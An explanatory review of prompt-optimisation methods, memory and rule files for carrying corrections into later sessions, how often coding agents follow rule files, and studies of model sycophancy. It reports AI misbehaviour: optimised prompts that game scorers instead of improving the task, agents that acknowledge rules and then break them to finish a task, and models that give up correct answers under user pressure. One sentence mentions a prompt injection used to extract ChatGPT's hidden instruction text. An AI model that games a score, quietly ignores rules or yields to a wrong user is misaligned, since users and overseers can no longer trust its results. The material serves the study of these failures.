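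In the PUPA task, a model rewrites a user's request so that an outside model can help without seeing private details. The first prompt described this in a couple of sentences and scored 82.3. The editor's next version included an instruction to replace names, dates and places with general terms, and scored 91.0. A later version, which scored 94.4, added advice the editor drew from particular failures, such as an instruction to describe a university course in general terms instead of giving its code.

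Later tests have had more mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), GEPA raised the average accuracy of six of eight models on chess puzzles, but four of the eight, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, did not improve significantly in statistical terms with any optimiser. Rong He compared GEPA with a plain eight-step loop on a small model. When the rounding rule was planted in the starting prompt, GEPA gained 14.4 points and the plain loop 14.5, both by removing the rule. When the rule was not planted, neither method improved the model on average.

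*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) introduces variants of GEPA that explore several revisions at once and run the full validation set 20 times instead of 30. At least one variant beat the other methods on seven of ten combinations of model and task.

### Agentic Context Engineering

Repeated rewriting can also erase useful information from earlier rounds. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that had accumulated 18,282 tokens of notes and had an accuracy of 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes.

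Their method, ACE, edits the text entry by entry instead of rewriting it all. The same model fills three roles. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector reads the attempt and extracts lessons, and a Curator turns the lessons into short entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the Generator. Ordinary code then adds new entries, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates, so no model can drop entries by summarising the list.

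Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate apps such as email, and on two sets of financial questions.

| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added to the prompt | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| GEPA | 46.4% | 72.5% |
| ACE, with correct answers | 59.4% | 81.9% |
| ACE, without correct answers | 57.2% | 77.1% |

ACE took 357 runs and about 2.6 hours to adapt to AppWorld, while GEPA took 1,434 runs and about 15 hours. ACE's prompts are longer, but they change little between requests, so a provider can store the processed text and charge less for reusing it. In one test with GPT-5.1, reusing the stored text cut input costs by 82.6%.

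Having the correct answers made little difference on AppWorld because the agent could see whether its code worked. The financial questions gave no such feedback, and when ACE learned from one set of them during use without the answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% because misleading lessons entered the list.

Models have trouble with many rules at once. ACE's long lists probably avoid this because an entry such as a tip about one app matters only when the agent uses that app. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that short instructions often work better for simpler tasks, such as HotpotQA.

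*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor that also lets an agent revise the procedure for building the context. It trained 13.6 times faster than ACE and needed 4.8 times fewer runs to reach a higher training accuracy.

### Criticism under fixed headings

The criticism in these loops can be about anything the editor notices. Yi, Khang and Park (2025), in *ZERA*, instead had a model assess every output under eight fixed principles: meaning accuracy, completeness, expression style, faithfulness, conciseness, correctness, structural alignment and reasoning quality. For each one, the model decides how much it matters for the task (a weight α from 0 to 1), gives a score *s* from 1 to 10, and suggests an improvement. The overall score is

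*u* = Σ αₖ*s*ₖ

Suppose one of VacationBot's plans scores 8 for correctness, 3 for completeness and 9 for conciseness, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other principles have no weight. The total is 4.0 + 0.9 + 1.8 = 6.7, and the low score for completeness shows the editor what to fix. ZERA uses the totals to choose three good outputs and two bad ones, and shows them to the editor along with recent prompts and the best prompt so far.

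The method starts from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and needs only 5 to 20 examples with reference answers. Its prompts beat the standard ones in most tests on nine datasets, using models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The fixed headings are meant to stop the prompt from fitting a few unusual examples too closely. But the method still depends on a model's judgement, because a model sets both the weights and the scores.

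### Does the written criticism do the work?

Some researchers describe written criticism as a "textual gradient". In ordinary training, a gradient shows how changing each weight would change the error, or loss, *L*. The training program then moves the weights θ a small step α in the direction that reduces it:

θ′ = θ − α ∂*L*/∂θ, where ∂*L*/∂θ = (∂*L*/∂*ŷ*)(∂*ŷ*/∂θ)

The second equation is the chain rule, which traces the error back through the output *ŷ*. In the textual version, θ is the prompt. A model first describes how the answer should change, then describes how the prompt should change to produce the improved answer, and then revises the prompt.

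In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts using training examples with deliberately wrong answers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with unusual operators, and accuracy did not fall significantly on any of them. If criticism behaved like a gradient, the wrong answers should have made the prompts worse. A hundred rounds of training on 30 examples also produced no sign of overfitting, and the prompts never led the model to reproduce the wrong answers.

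Asking a model to paraphrase the prompt, with no examples, did not help. Asking it to improve the prompt helped on science and arithmetic, and letting it read outputs and feedback worked even better on arithmetic and the logic puzzles. Melcer and colleagues think the loop mostly produces general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to finish, and rarely anything specific to a particular question. Some of their comparisons had only five runs per condition and could have missed moderate effects.

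Rong He's planted rules provide a more direct test, because the fault in the prompt is known. A revision counted as neutralising a rule if it repaired at least half of the failures the rule had caused. Editors neutralised the rule in 44% of cases when they had seen a failure from the category it affected, and in 16% when they had not. Relevant criticism therefore helped, but editors still failed to neutralise the harmful rule more than half the time.

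The editors often misidentified the cause of an error. A second planted rule told the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the scorer expected "5". In 7 of 12 such cases the editor mentioned the rule in its diagnosis, but in 6 of those 7 it wrongly attributed the error to the model not following the rule. None of the 12 revisions neutralised the rule, and two stated it more firmly. The editor's instructions to keep the format of the final answer might have contributed, but only 1 of 11 revisions neutralised the rule when Rong He explicitly allowed changes to the format.

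In a second experiment, Rong He kept the target question fixed and varied only the failure shown to the editor. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 points more often after seeing the target's own failure than after seeing another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the difference was 7 points and could have been chance. The experiments did not test large models, which may diagnose failures better.

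Public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that revise their own code, show no such effect. Across 145 revisions, the agents fixed the failure that prompted the revision 8.3% of the time and their other failures 11.6% of the time. The model that wrote the code received only a general proposal based on the failure, not the failure itself.

These results are consistent if criticism helps most when the prompt contains a specific, correctable fault. Melcer and colleagues started from one-line prompts, which contained no bad rules but left plenty of room for general advice. VacationBot's conflicting rules are more like the planted ones, so its developer should gain more from showing the editor the conversations in which the rules clashed.

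### What the score rewards

The loop improves whatever the score measures, which may not be what the developer wants. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing GEPA's score. The reversed search added trivia about honey and dolphins to the prompt, which cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model printed the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

A false rule can even raise the score. Melcer and colleagues used logic puzzles that ask who is telling the truth, and occasionally the right answer is "unknown". One of the best prompts included a rule that every puzzle had a definite answer. The rule had entered the prompt after a critic model wrongly marked an "unknown" as a mistake. It stayed in because Claude answered "unknown" far too often, so discouraging that answer corrected more answers than it made wrong.

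Other gains come from learning how the scorer reads answers. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 85.2% to 90.8%. GEPA's prompt told the model to print only the boxed answer and to use exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had almost matched the expected ones now matched. This helps if another program has to read the answers, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

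Optimising a prompt for a score can make the model worse at meeting requirements the score doesn't measure. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA and two other optimisers on HotpotQA. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, but valid citations, which were not scored, fell by 11 to 42 points. The new prompts encouraged the model to reason before answering, so many replies reached the 200-token limit before the answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost all of the decline disappeared.

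Even a correct average score doesn't show how many individual answers changed. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted the answers that each optimised prompt fixed and broke. In five of nine set-ups, the number of answers that changed was at least five times the net difference. In one case, 17 answers changed for a net difference of one. So even if the average rises by a point, some users could find that questions that used to work no longer do.

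### What an ordinary user lacks

All of these methods need a set of examples and a score. For most tasks, Agrawal and colleagues used at least 100 examples for training and at least as many for validation. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a smaller set-up, with 24 of each, that still used 240 scored runs. A company can collect examples from its logs and pay for the runs, but a traveller disappointed with an itinerary has only that one example and an opinion about it.

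The score is the harder part, since many complaints, such as "too generic", are about faults that a program can't recognise.

A user can do the first half of the loop by pasting a prompt, a bad reply and a complaint into a chat and asking for a better prompt, but this is risky without the second half. When Rong He's editor revised instructions that contained no planted error, accuracy fell by 19 points on average, and only 4 of 27 revisions did better than the original. Accuracy fell by 26 points when the revision reworded a line about the length and format of answers, compared with 5 points when it left that line alone. A user who wants a model to fix one principle should therefore ask it to change only that principle and keep the rest of the prompt word for word.

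## Carrying corrections into later sessions

People who can't edit a model's system prompt can still carry a correction into later sessions, mainly through custom instructions, memory stores and rule files. With any of these, a correction can disappear before it reaches the model, or reach it and have no effect.

### Where a saved correction goes

| Method | Who writes it | When the model receives it | What can go wrong |
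|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The user, in the settings | In every new conversation | The model overlooks an instruction or applies it where it doesn't belong |
| Memory store | Usually a model, from what the user said | When the software finds the note relevant | The software doesn't save the correction, distorts it or fails to find it again |
| Rule file | A developer, and sometimes the agent | At the start of a session, or when the agent works in a certain folder | The agent doesn't load the file, or loads it and breaks the rule |

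OpenAI's pages differ slightly on when a change to custom instructions takes effect. *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, a help page, says they apply immediately to all chats, while *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) says they apply to new conversations. It is therefore safer to start a new conversation after changing an instruction.

ChatGPT's custom instructions began as an addition to the system prompt. In July 2023, Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* quoted the text that ChatGPT added around a user's description of themselves. The text included a statement that the description was "not relevant to 99% of requests" and an instruction to consider how closely each request was related to it. The wording may have changed since, but it shows how a saved preference can have no effect if the model treats it as irrelevant. OpenAI warned at the time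 that ChatGPT might overlook instructions or apply them when the user didn't intend it, as quoted in SlashGear's *ChatGPT's New Custom Instructions Let It Remember Things About You Between Chats*.

In the usual memory store, as *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one component turns conversations into short entries, a database keeps them, and a retriever picks out the entries that seem relevant to the current request. ChatGPT keeps memories that the user asks it to save and also draws details from past chats automatically, according to fone.tips, a tips site that summarises OpenAI's documentation.

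A correction therefore has to get through three steps before the model sees it. First, the software has to detect it. *MindMemOS* (2026), which describes a memory system from Huawei, points out that corrections are easily lost after a session because people make them in ordinary conversation, without mentioning memory. Second, the entry has to preserve what the user meant. "Skip the museums" could be about one afternoon with tired children or about every future trip. Huawei's system distinguishes three kinds of correction: those for the current task, which it doesn't store as lasting memories; those for a particular situation, which it stores with conditions attached; and those that hold in the long term. Third, the retriever has to find the entry. A search for notes that resemble "plan a weekend in Lisbon" may miss "ask about my interests first", because the two have few words or ideas in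 common.

Rule files avoid the retrieval step, since the agent loads the whole file. They are common in programming, and *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories that contain one. But an agent loads only certain files. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), Claude Code reads the main CLAUDE.md file when a session starts, and reads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders when its work touches those folders. In the versions McMillan tested, it did not read AGENTS.md, the file many other agents use, unless CLAUDE.md imported it. A developer could therefore write a correction in AGENTS.md that Claude Code never reads.

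### Users who assume a memory

Some users expect a chatbot to remember earlier conversations when it can't. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about Python programming from the WildChat collection. The WildChat chatbot, which ran in 2023 and 2024, had no accounts and no memory of past sessions. In eight conversations, the user referred to an earlier one as if the chatbot could see it. One user asked it to repeat a system message they had given it before.

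The chatbot didn't always correct users who assumed it remembered earlier conversations. When one user explained that their laptop had died during a previous conversation about physics, it asked whether they would like to continue. Five other users made the opposite mistake of assuming that a command such as "clear" would reset the conversation. The old text stayed in the context, and the chatbot never told them that the command didn't exist.

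Eight conversations are too few to show how common the belief is, and O'Brien and colleagues had to infer what users believed from what they wrote. Many chatbots now have some memory, so the more likely mistake may be to assume that the chatbot saved a particular correction. If the product has a list of saved memories, users can look for the correction there and read what was saved.

### Having a correction and acting on it

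Zhou and colleagues measured how a model behaves once it receives a saved correction. They used 32 transcripts of roughly a million tokens each, from about two months of one person's work with coding agents. They found 142 cases in which they could match a correction with behaviour that broke it. They set aside 19 cases with recurring complaints as test tasks and removed the user's preference from each prompt. The tasks contained 29 checks in total, covering behaviour such as cleaning up files, following a workflow and keeping to a style. They drew the saved notes and rules from the other 123 cases.

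Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions. In the table's example, a user complains that the agent has left debug files behind again.

| Condition | What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | Only the task | 31.6% |
| Retrieval memory | Up to five notes found by Mem0, a memory system, such as a note that the user likes debug files cleaned up | 42.5% |
| All rules | All 29 written rules, including one to remove temporary files before stopping | 55.0% |
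| Relevant rules | Only the written rules that applied to the task | 54.0% |
| Scoped rules with checks | The relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus a check of the agent's work against them | 70.1% |

Irrelevant rules do not seem to have caused the access–compliance gap. Removing them changed the result by only one percentage point, or about two of the 174 checks. Zhou and colleagues observed that an agent sometimes acknowledged a correction, or even repeated it in its plan, without following it. In other cases the agent recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task.

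Adding conditions and checks raised compliance by 16 points over the relevant rules alone. The experiment changed the form of the rules and added the checks at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The percentages also reflect one person's habits and complaints. Zhou and colleagues chose a single user to keep differences between people out of the comparison, but another user's rules might be much easier or harder to follow.

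### How TellOnce turns a complaint into a rule

In response, Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, a system that runs alongside a coding agent without changing the agent's weights. It first checks each user message for possible lasting corrections, flagging doubtful cases instead of dropping them. It then uses the recent conversation to work out what the user was referring to, but any rule it writes must be based on the user's own words.

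TellOnce then decides whether to keep the correction and how widely to apply it. "Refactor this file" is a request, so TellOnce stores nothing. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a correction that expires with the task. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project, even if the user says it only once. When the meaning or scope is unclear, TellOnce checks up to five earlier passages in the session and tries once more. If either is still unclear, it creates no rule.

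TellOnce then compares the new correction with its existing rules, and can reuse, revise or replace a rule or add a new one. If someone who prefers concise answers writes "be detailed this time", TellOnce keeps the stored rule, but it changes the rule if they write "from now on, be more detailed". An exception stays attached to the rule it modifies, and TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it. This is meant to prevent the contradictions that build up when a system adds every complaint to a list as a new rule.

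Finally, it tries to prepare a check for each rule.

| Type of rule | What TellOnce does with it |
|---|---|
| Simple, without exceptions, and easy to compute, such as a word limit | Has a program check it |
| Clear, but needing judgement | Has a language model check it against written criteria |
| Clear, but without a check that proves reliable | Shows it to the agent as guidance only |
| Ambiguous | Neither shows it to the agent nor checks it |

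Before using a check, TellOnce tests it on three to nine invented examples, including some that obey the rule, some that break it and some to which it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the examples without being given the intended answers. TellOnce rejects the check if any label differs from the intended answer or if the check gives a wrong result on any example. It can revise a rejected check up to three times before using guidance instead.

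One of the paper's example rules is to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed. Suppose a program retries a connection once, and a comment explains that an old proxy server closes idle connections. The check fails if the agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, and passes if the agent rewords the comment but keeps the reason. A simple search for the old wording would have rejected the reworded comment. If the checker has no record of the original comment, it returns "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.

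In later tasks, TellOnce selects the rules that apply and puts them in the agent's context, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take priority. In the experiments, it could check the work before the agent took an action, after the agent produced a file, and before the agent delivered its reply. It could block a proposed action or request up to three revisions per user message. The agent could appeal against a judgement by supplying evidence.

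### Tests on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether corrections carried over by having agents learn from one set of tasks and then work on another without further feedback. They used 8 scenarios for learning and 16 for testing from ClawArena, a benchmark in which the available information keeps changing. From MemoryArena, they used 30 travel-planning tasks for learning and 60 for testing. During learning, a language model played three users with different preferences and corrected the agent at most once per question.

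The table gives the share of test questions or rounds in which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences, so lower is better. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

| Test and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
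| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Even without the checks, TellOnce's written rules did better than PGMem in every row, so a large part of the benefit came from deciding what to save and how to phrase it. The checks added at most 2.7 points on the travel tasks. On ClawArena they added about 15 or 16 points, which was more than half of the total improvement for Claude Haiku 4.5. A clear rule may be enough when the model tends to follow it, and checks matter more when it doesn't. The agents' scores on the tasks themselves stayed about the same.

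The simulated users are the main weakness of these tests. They had fixed profiles listing preferences, conditions and exceptions, whereas real people are vaguer, change their minds and often don't bother to complain. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation with one real user's correction history, but acknowledge that it can't reproduce long-term use. The results also varied widely between the three profiles in some test conditions, and the researchers did not give the other systems the extra computation that TellOnce used.

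The installable plugin is more limited than the version used in the experiments. In Claude Code, it checks the reply when the agent stops. A programmed check can block the agent if the user turns that option on, but a language model's judgement produces only an alert for a later turn.

Corrections about the quality of the work carried over less. Agents with TellOnce learned from 60 programming tasks and then attempted 49 others from a benchmark called SWE-Together. Their first answers scored 38.2 instead of 36.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 38.6 instead of 37.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains are small, perhaps because a complaint about one program often has little relevance to the next. After further conversation with a simulated user, the gain for Sol rose to 5.4 points, while Luna's fell to 0.6.

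### Whether memory systems learn from feedback

Ai and colleagues asked more broadly whether feedback on past tasks makes a system better at new ones. They assembled 11 existing datasets covering general, legal and academic work in two languages. A language model simulated the user and commented on answers to four fifths of the tasks. The researchers then tested each system on the remaining fifth.

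In one comparison, none of three memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, consistently beat a much simpler approach that kept the old conversations and searched them for passages resembling the new task. Systems with some form of memory mostly did better than the same model without any, but on tasks with short requests and long answers, the model without memory did best.

Ai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the memory systems store everything as facts. A system can look up a fact such as "The user lives in Leeds", but "The last summary buried the main finding" is a lesson about how to do a task, and the system has to recognise later tasks where it applies. The developers had also tested the memory systems mainly on questions about long conversations, and on one such dataset the systems did beat a basic keyword search.

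The memory systems could also be slow. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds to process the material for one case, and Mem0 was too slow for the researchers to finish testing it on some of the longest inputs.

These results are weaker evidence about the best current products. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the feedback was again simulated, although human annotators had trouble telling it from real feedback. The benchmark also measures the quality of answers, so a system could score poorly and still remember that someone is vegetarian. The results do fit with TellOnce's, in which a general-purpose memory helped much less than rules written specifically to change behaviour.

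### How often agents follow rule files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied rule files in real projects. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, they examined 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that coding agents had made in 268 repositories, and matched each commit with the version of the rule file in force at the time. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a short program to check each instruction that leaves visible evidence when followed. Following an instruction such as "run the linter" usually leaves none, because the finished files look the same whether or not the agent ran it.

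The researchers could test 2,053 instructions on at least one relevant commit. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied, but this varied widely between instructions. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% some of the time.

| Type of instruction | Instructions tested | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
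| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Copilot followed 66.0% of its instructions on average, Claude Code 52.2% and OpenAI's Codex 51.2%. When the researchers kept only instructions with at least five relevant commits, Copilot still led Claude Code, and instructions about implementation details still differed from those about testing. The other differences between types of instruction did not hold up. The agents worked on different projects with different rule files, so Copilot may have had easier instructions.

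The all-or-nothing pattern is partly due to thin evidence. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were also at one extreme. This suggests that a rule that has failed several times will probably keep failing, and that its author should reword it or enforce it some other way.

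The individual percentages are rough. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that only 71.3% tested what the instruction required. Some accepted only the exact file name that the instruction gave as an example, which made agents look less compliant than they were. Many others reported success whenever they found nothing to check, so any irrelevant commits that the researchers' filter missed would have raised the scores. The study also did not compare these agents with agents that lacked the rule file, so they may have followed some of the instructions without it.

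### The layout of a rule file

McMillan avoided that last problem by testing a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The rule in the file required Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. McMillan then ran 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the rule.

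| What varied | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position: five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Files: one, two, or two plus files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradiction in another file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For length and contradiction, the data in a further analysis were roughly ten to twenty times more likely if there was no effect than under the alternative tested. The evidence against an effect is weaker for position and number of files, where the tests could have missed an effect of up to about six points.

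This is consistent with the finding that models have trouble with many rules at once, because McMillan measured compliance with only one rule as the rest of the file grew, and didn't count how many of the other rules the agent broke. McMillan also tested only one contradiction. More worryingly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out the comment in about a third of functions, although the rule was too simple to misunderstand.

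The task mattered far more than the layout. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function in a session. At that rate, an agent that follows a rule 70% of the time would follow it about 57% of the time ten functions later. However, much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks had no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

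Moving a rule to the top of a rule file or splitting the file may therefore do little to improve compliance. Dividing a long job into shorter sessions might help more, although the study didn't test that.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

Sharma's system, ContextCov, turns a rule file into checks that run while the agent works. It first uses the file's headings to determine the scope of each rule. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then writes a small program for each rule. Some of these programs intercept commands, so an agent that tries to run a forbidden one gets an error message quoting the rule. Others search the code for banned patterns or trace dependencies between parts of a project. For rules that need judgement, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

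Sharma tested it on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The tasks were older than rule files, so a language model wrote a rule file for each project from its existing documentation.

| Method | Final changes with no violations | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file in the context | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rule file plus comments from a language model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
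| Rule file plus ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column favours ContextCov, because the same checks that gave the agent feedback also determined the score. If a check implemented a rule incorrectly, an agent that passed it would still have counted as compliant. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the violations the checks had found in the projects' existing code and agreed with 82.8% of them. The second column is more independent because it comes from the benchmark's own tests, and it shows a small but statistically significant improvement.

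The 50.3% figure is doubtful. Sharma concludes that comments from a language model made compliance worse, but the paper gives the same numbers (151 clean changes out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations) for that model's own ratings of the changes. One set may have been copied from the other by mistake. The comments were at least less efficient, since 28% of those runs used up all five rounds of feedback, compared with 10% for ContextCov.

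ContextCov interprets unclear rules strictly. If a file says to use pnpm, a tool for installing software packages, ContextCov blocks three rival tools throughout the project, even if the author meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma argues that this is better than letting violations through, because a developer can add an exception. Strict checks could be very irritating if many rules are vague. A check that enforces a mistaken or outdated rule also makes that rule harder to get around.

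### Reminding the model or checking its work

A reminder in the context is easy to add and works for anything a person can put into words, including tone. It is enough when an occasional lapse does little harm and the user will notice it. The travel-planning results suggest that good wording can achieve most of the intended effect. A user who wants a correction to last should also say so, as in "from now on, whenever I mention a destination, ask what I enjoy before planning".

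A check is worth adding when a lapse would be serious or hard to notice. Its timing matters because a check that runs after an action can report a deleted file but can't restore it. For VacationBot, a language model could check whether a plan reflects the traveller's interests if it receives those interests and a specific question to answer. Such a check is closer to TellOnce's checks, and to the narrow questions that LLM judges answer well, than to a general request for criticism.

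Someone using an ordinary chat window can't install a check that blocks a reply. They can ask the model to compare its draft with one particular rule before answering, but the same model is then writing and checking. Asking models to review their own work helped only slightly in Vasileva's tests with many rules, so the user still has to check the reply themselves when a rule is important.

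## Corrections that are mistaken, misapplied or out of date

A model that follows corrections reliably will follow bad ones too. Some corrections are false, as when VacationBot correctly says that cars in Japan drive on the left and the traveller insists that they drive on the right. Others are true but applied in the wrong context, as when the bot uses one traveller's love of temples to plan a trip for her colleagues. A correction can also go out of date. A parent who told the bot to skip museums because the children were small may want to include them once the children are teenagers.

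### Questioning a right answer

The simplest way to challenge an answer is to ask "Are you sure?", which gives the model no new information. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early experiment in which this question led ten models to change 46% of their answers on average.

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, compared three ways of challenging a model's answer. They gave five models 2,511 arithmetic word problems that had an answer and 2,600 that didn't, such as one about rows containing minus six crayons. After each reply, they asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct, or wrote "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it wasn't the right answer to any of the solvable problems. The table shows the results for the solvable problems, with ranges covering the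 three challenges.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | at most 62.1% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers, whether right or wrong, while DeepSeek often switched, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Claude kept its right answers and corrected some of its wrong ones, but it got only about 50 of these problems wrong, so its correction rate is only a rough estimate. DeepSeek and Mistral may have done worse than the table implies, because the paper's appendix gives much lower figures for their overall accuracy after the challenges (37% and 40%).

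Claude was much easier to mislead on the problems without an answer. It had wrongly answered more than half of them. When the user only asked if it was sure, it withdrew 34% to 46% of those wrong answers, but when the user suggested 36, it withdrew only 13%. It gave 36 as the answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 problems. GPT-4o showed no such tendency to adopt the user's number. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar effect on short factual questions, where almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the answer the user proposes.

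### Sycophancy in current models

Giving in to a user who is wrong is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. Newer models still vary widely in how readily they give in. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up bridges and roofs. Each model first solved the problems. It then received correct solutions from a simulated student, who insisted that these solutions were wrong and that friends, professors and the textbook all had a different result.

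| Model | Problems solved alone | Correct student work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

A model's skill at solving the problems was a poor predictor of whether it would accept a correct solution. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many problems as GPT-6 Astra but rejected correct solutions far more often. On problems a model had already solved, the rejection rate ranged from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

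Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test how the models judged correct work when the student asked a neutral question, so some of these rejections may be ordinary checking mistakes. The student's message also gave the models some reason to doubt the work, since someone whose professor and textbook both disagree with them is usually wrong, but the models had everything they needed to check it.

A single score can also hide what kind of pressure a model gives in to. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven commercial models, comparing each line of pushback with the same exchange without it. On moral questions, the ranking of models by how much they moved when a user stated the opposite opinion was almost uncorrelated (−0.01) with the ranking by how much they moved when a user merely disputed the answer. A fairly confident opposing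 opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often, while a mild dispute added 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22.

The effect of both kinds of pushback was nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers already varied from one attempt to the next. A model is therefore less likely to change an answer it is confident in, whether the criticism is right or wrong.

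### Easy to steer, easy to mislead

A model that never gave in would also never accept a correction. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for when a challenge does more good than harm. Suppose a share *a* of a model's first answers are right. After a challenge, the model abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by

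Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

so the challenge helps only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*).

Qwen3-4B, one of the small models that Lee tested, initially got 66.0% of its answers right. After a challenge, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Its accuracy therefore rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, or 5.7 points. Its break-even accuracy on this test is 0.432 / 0.568, or 76%. This threshold changes from test to test because both rates do. On an easier set of science questions, the model started at 85.9% and still gained 3.9 points. It corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 3.6% of its right ones, so its break-even accuracy was about 93%.

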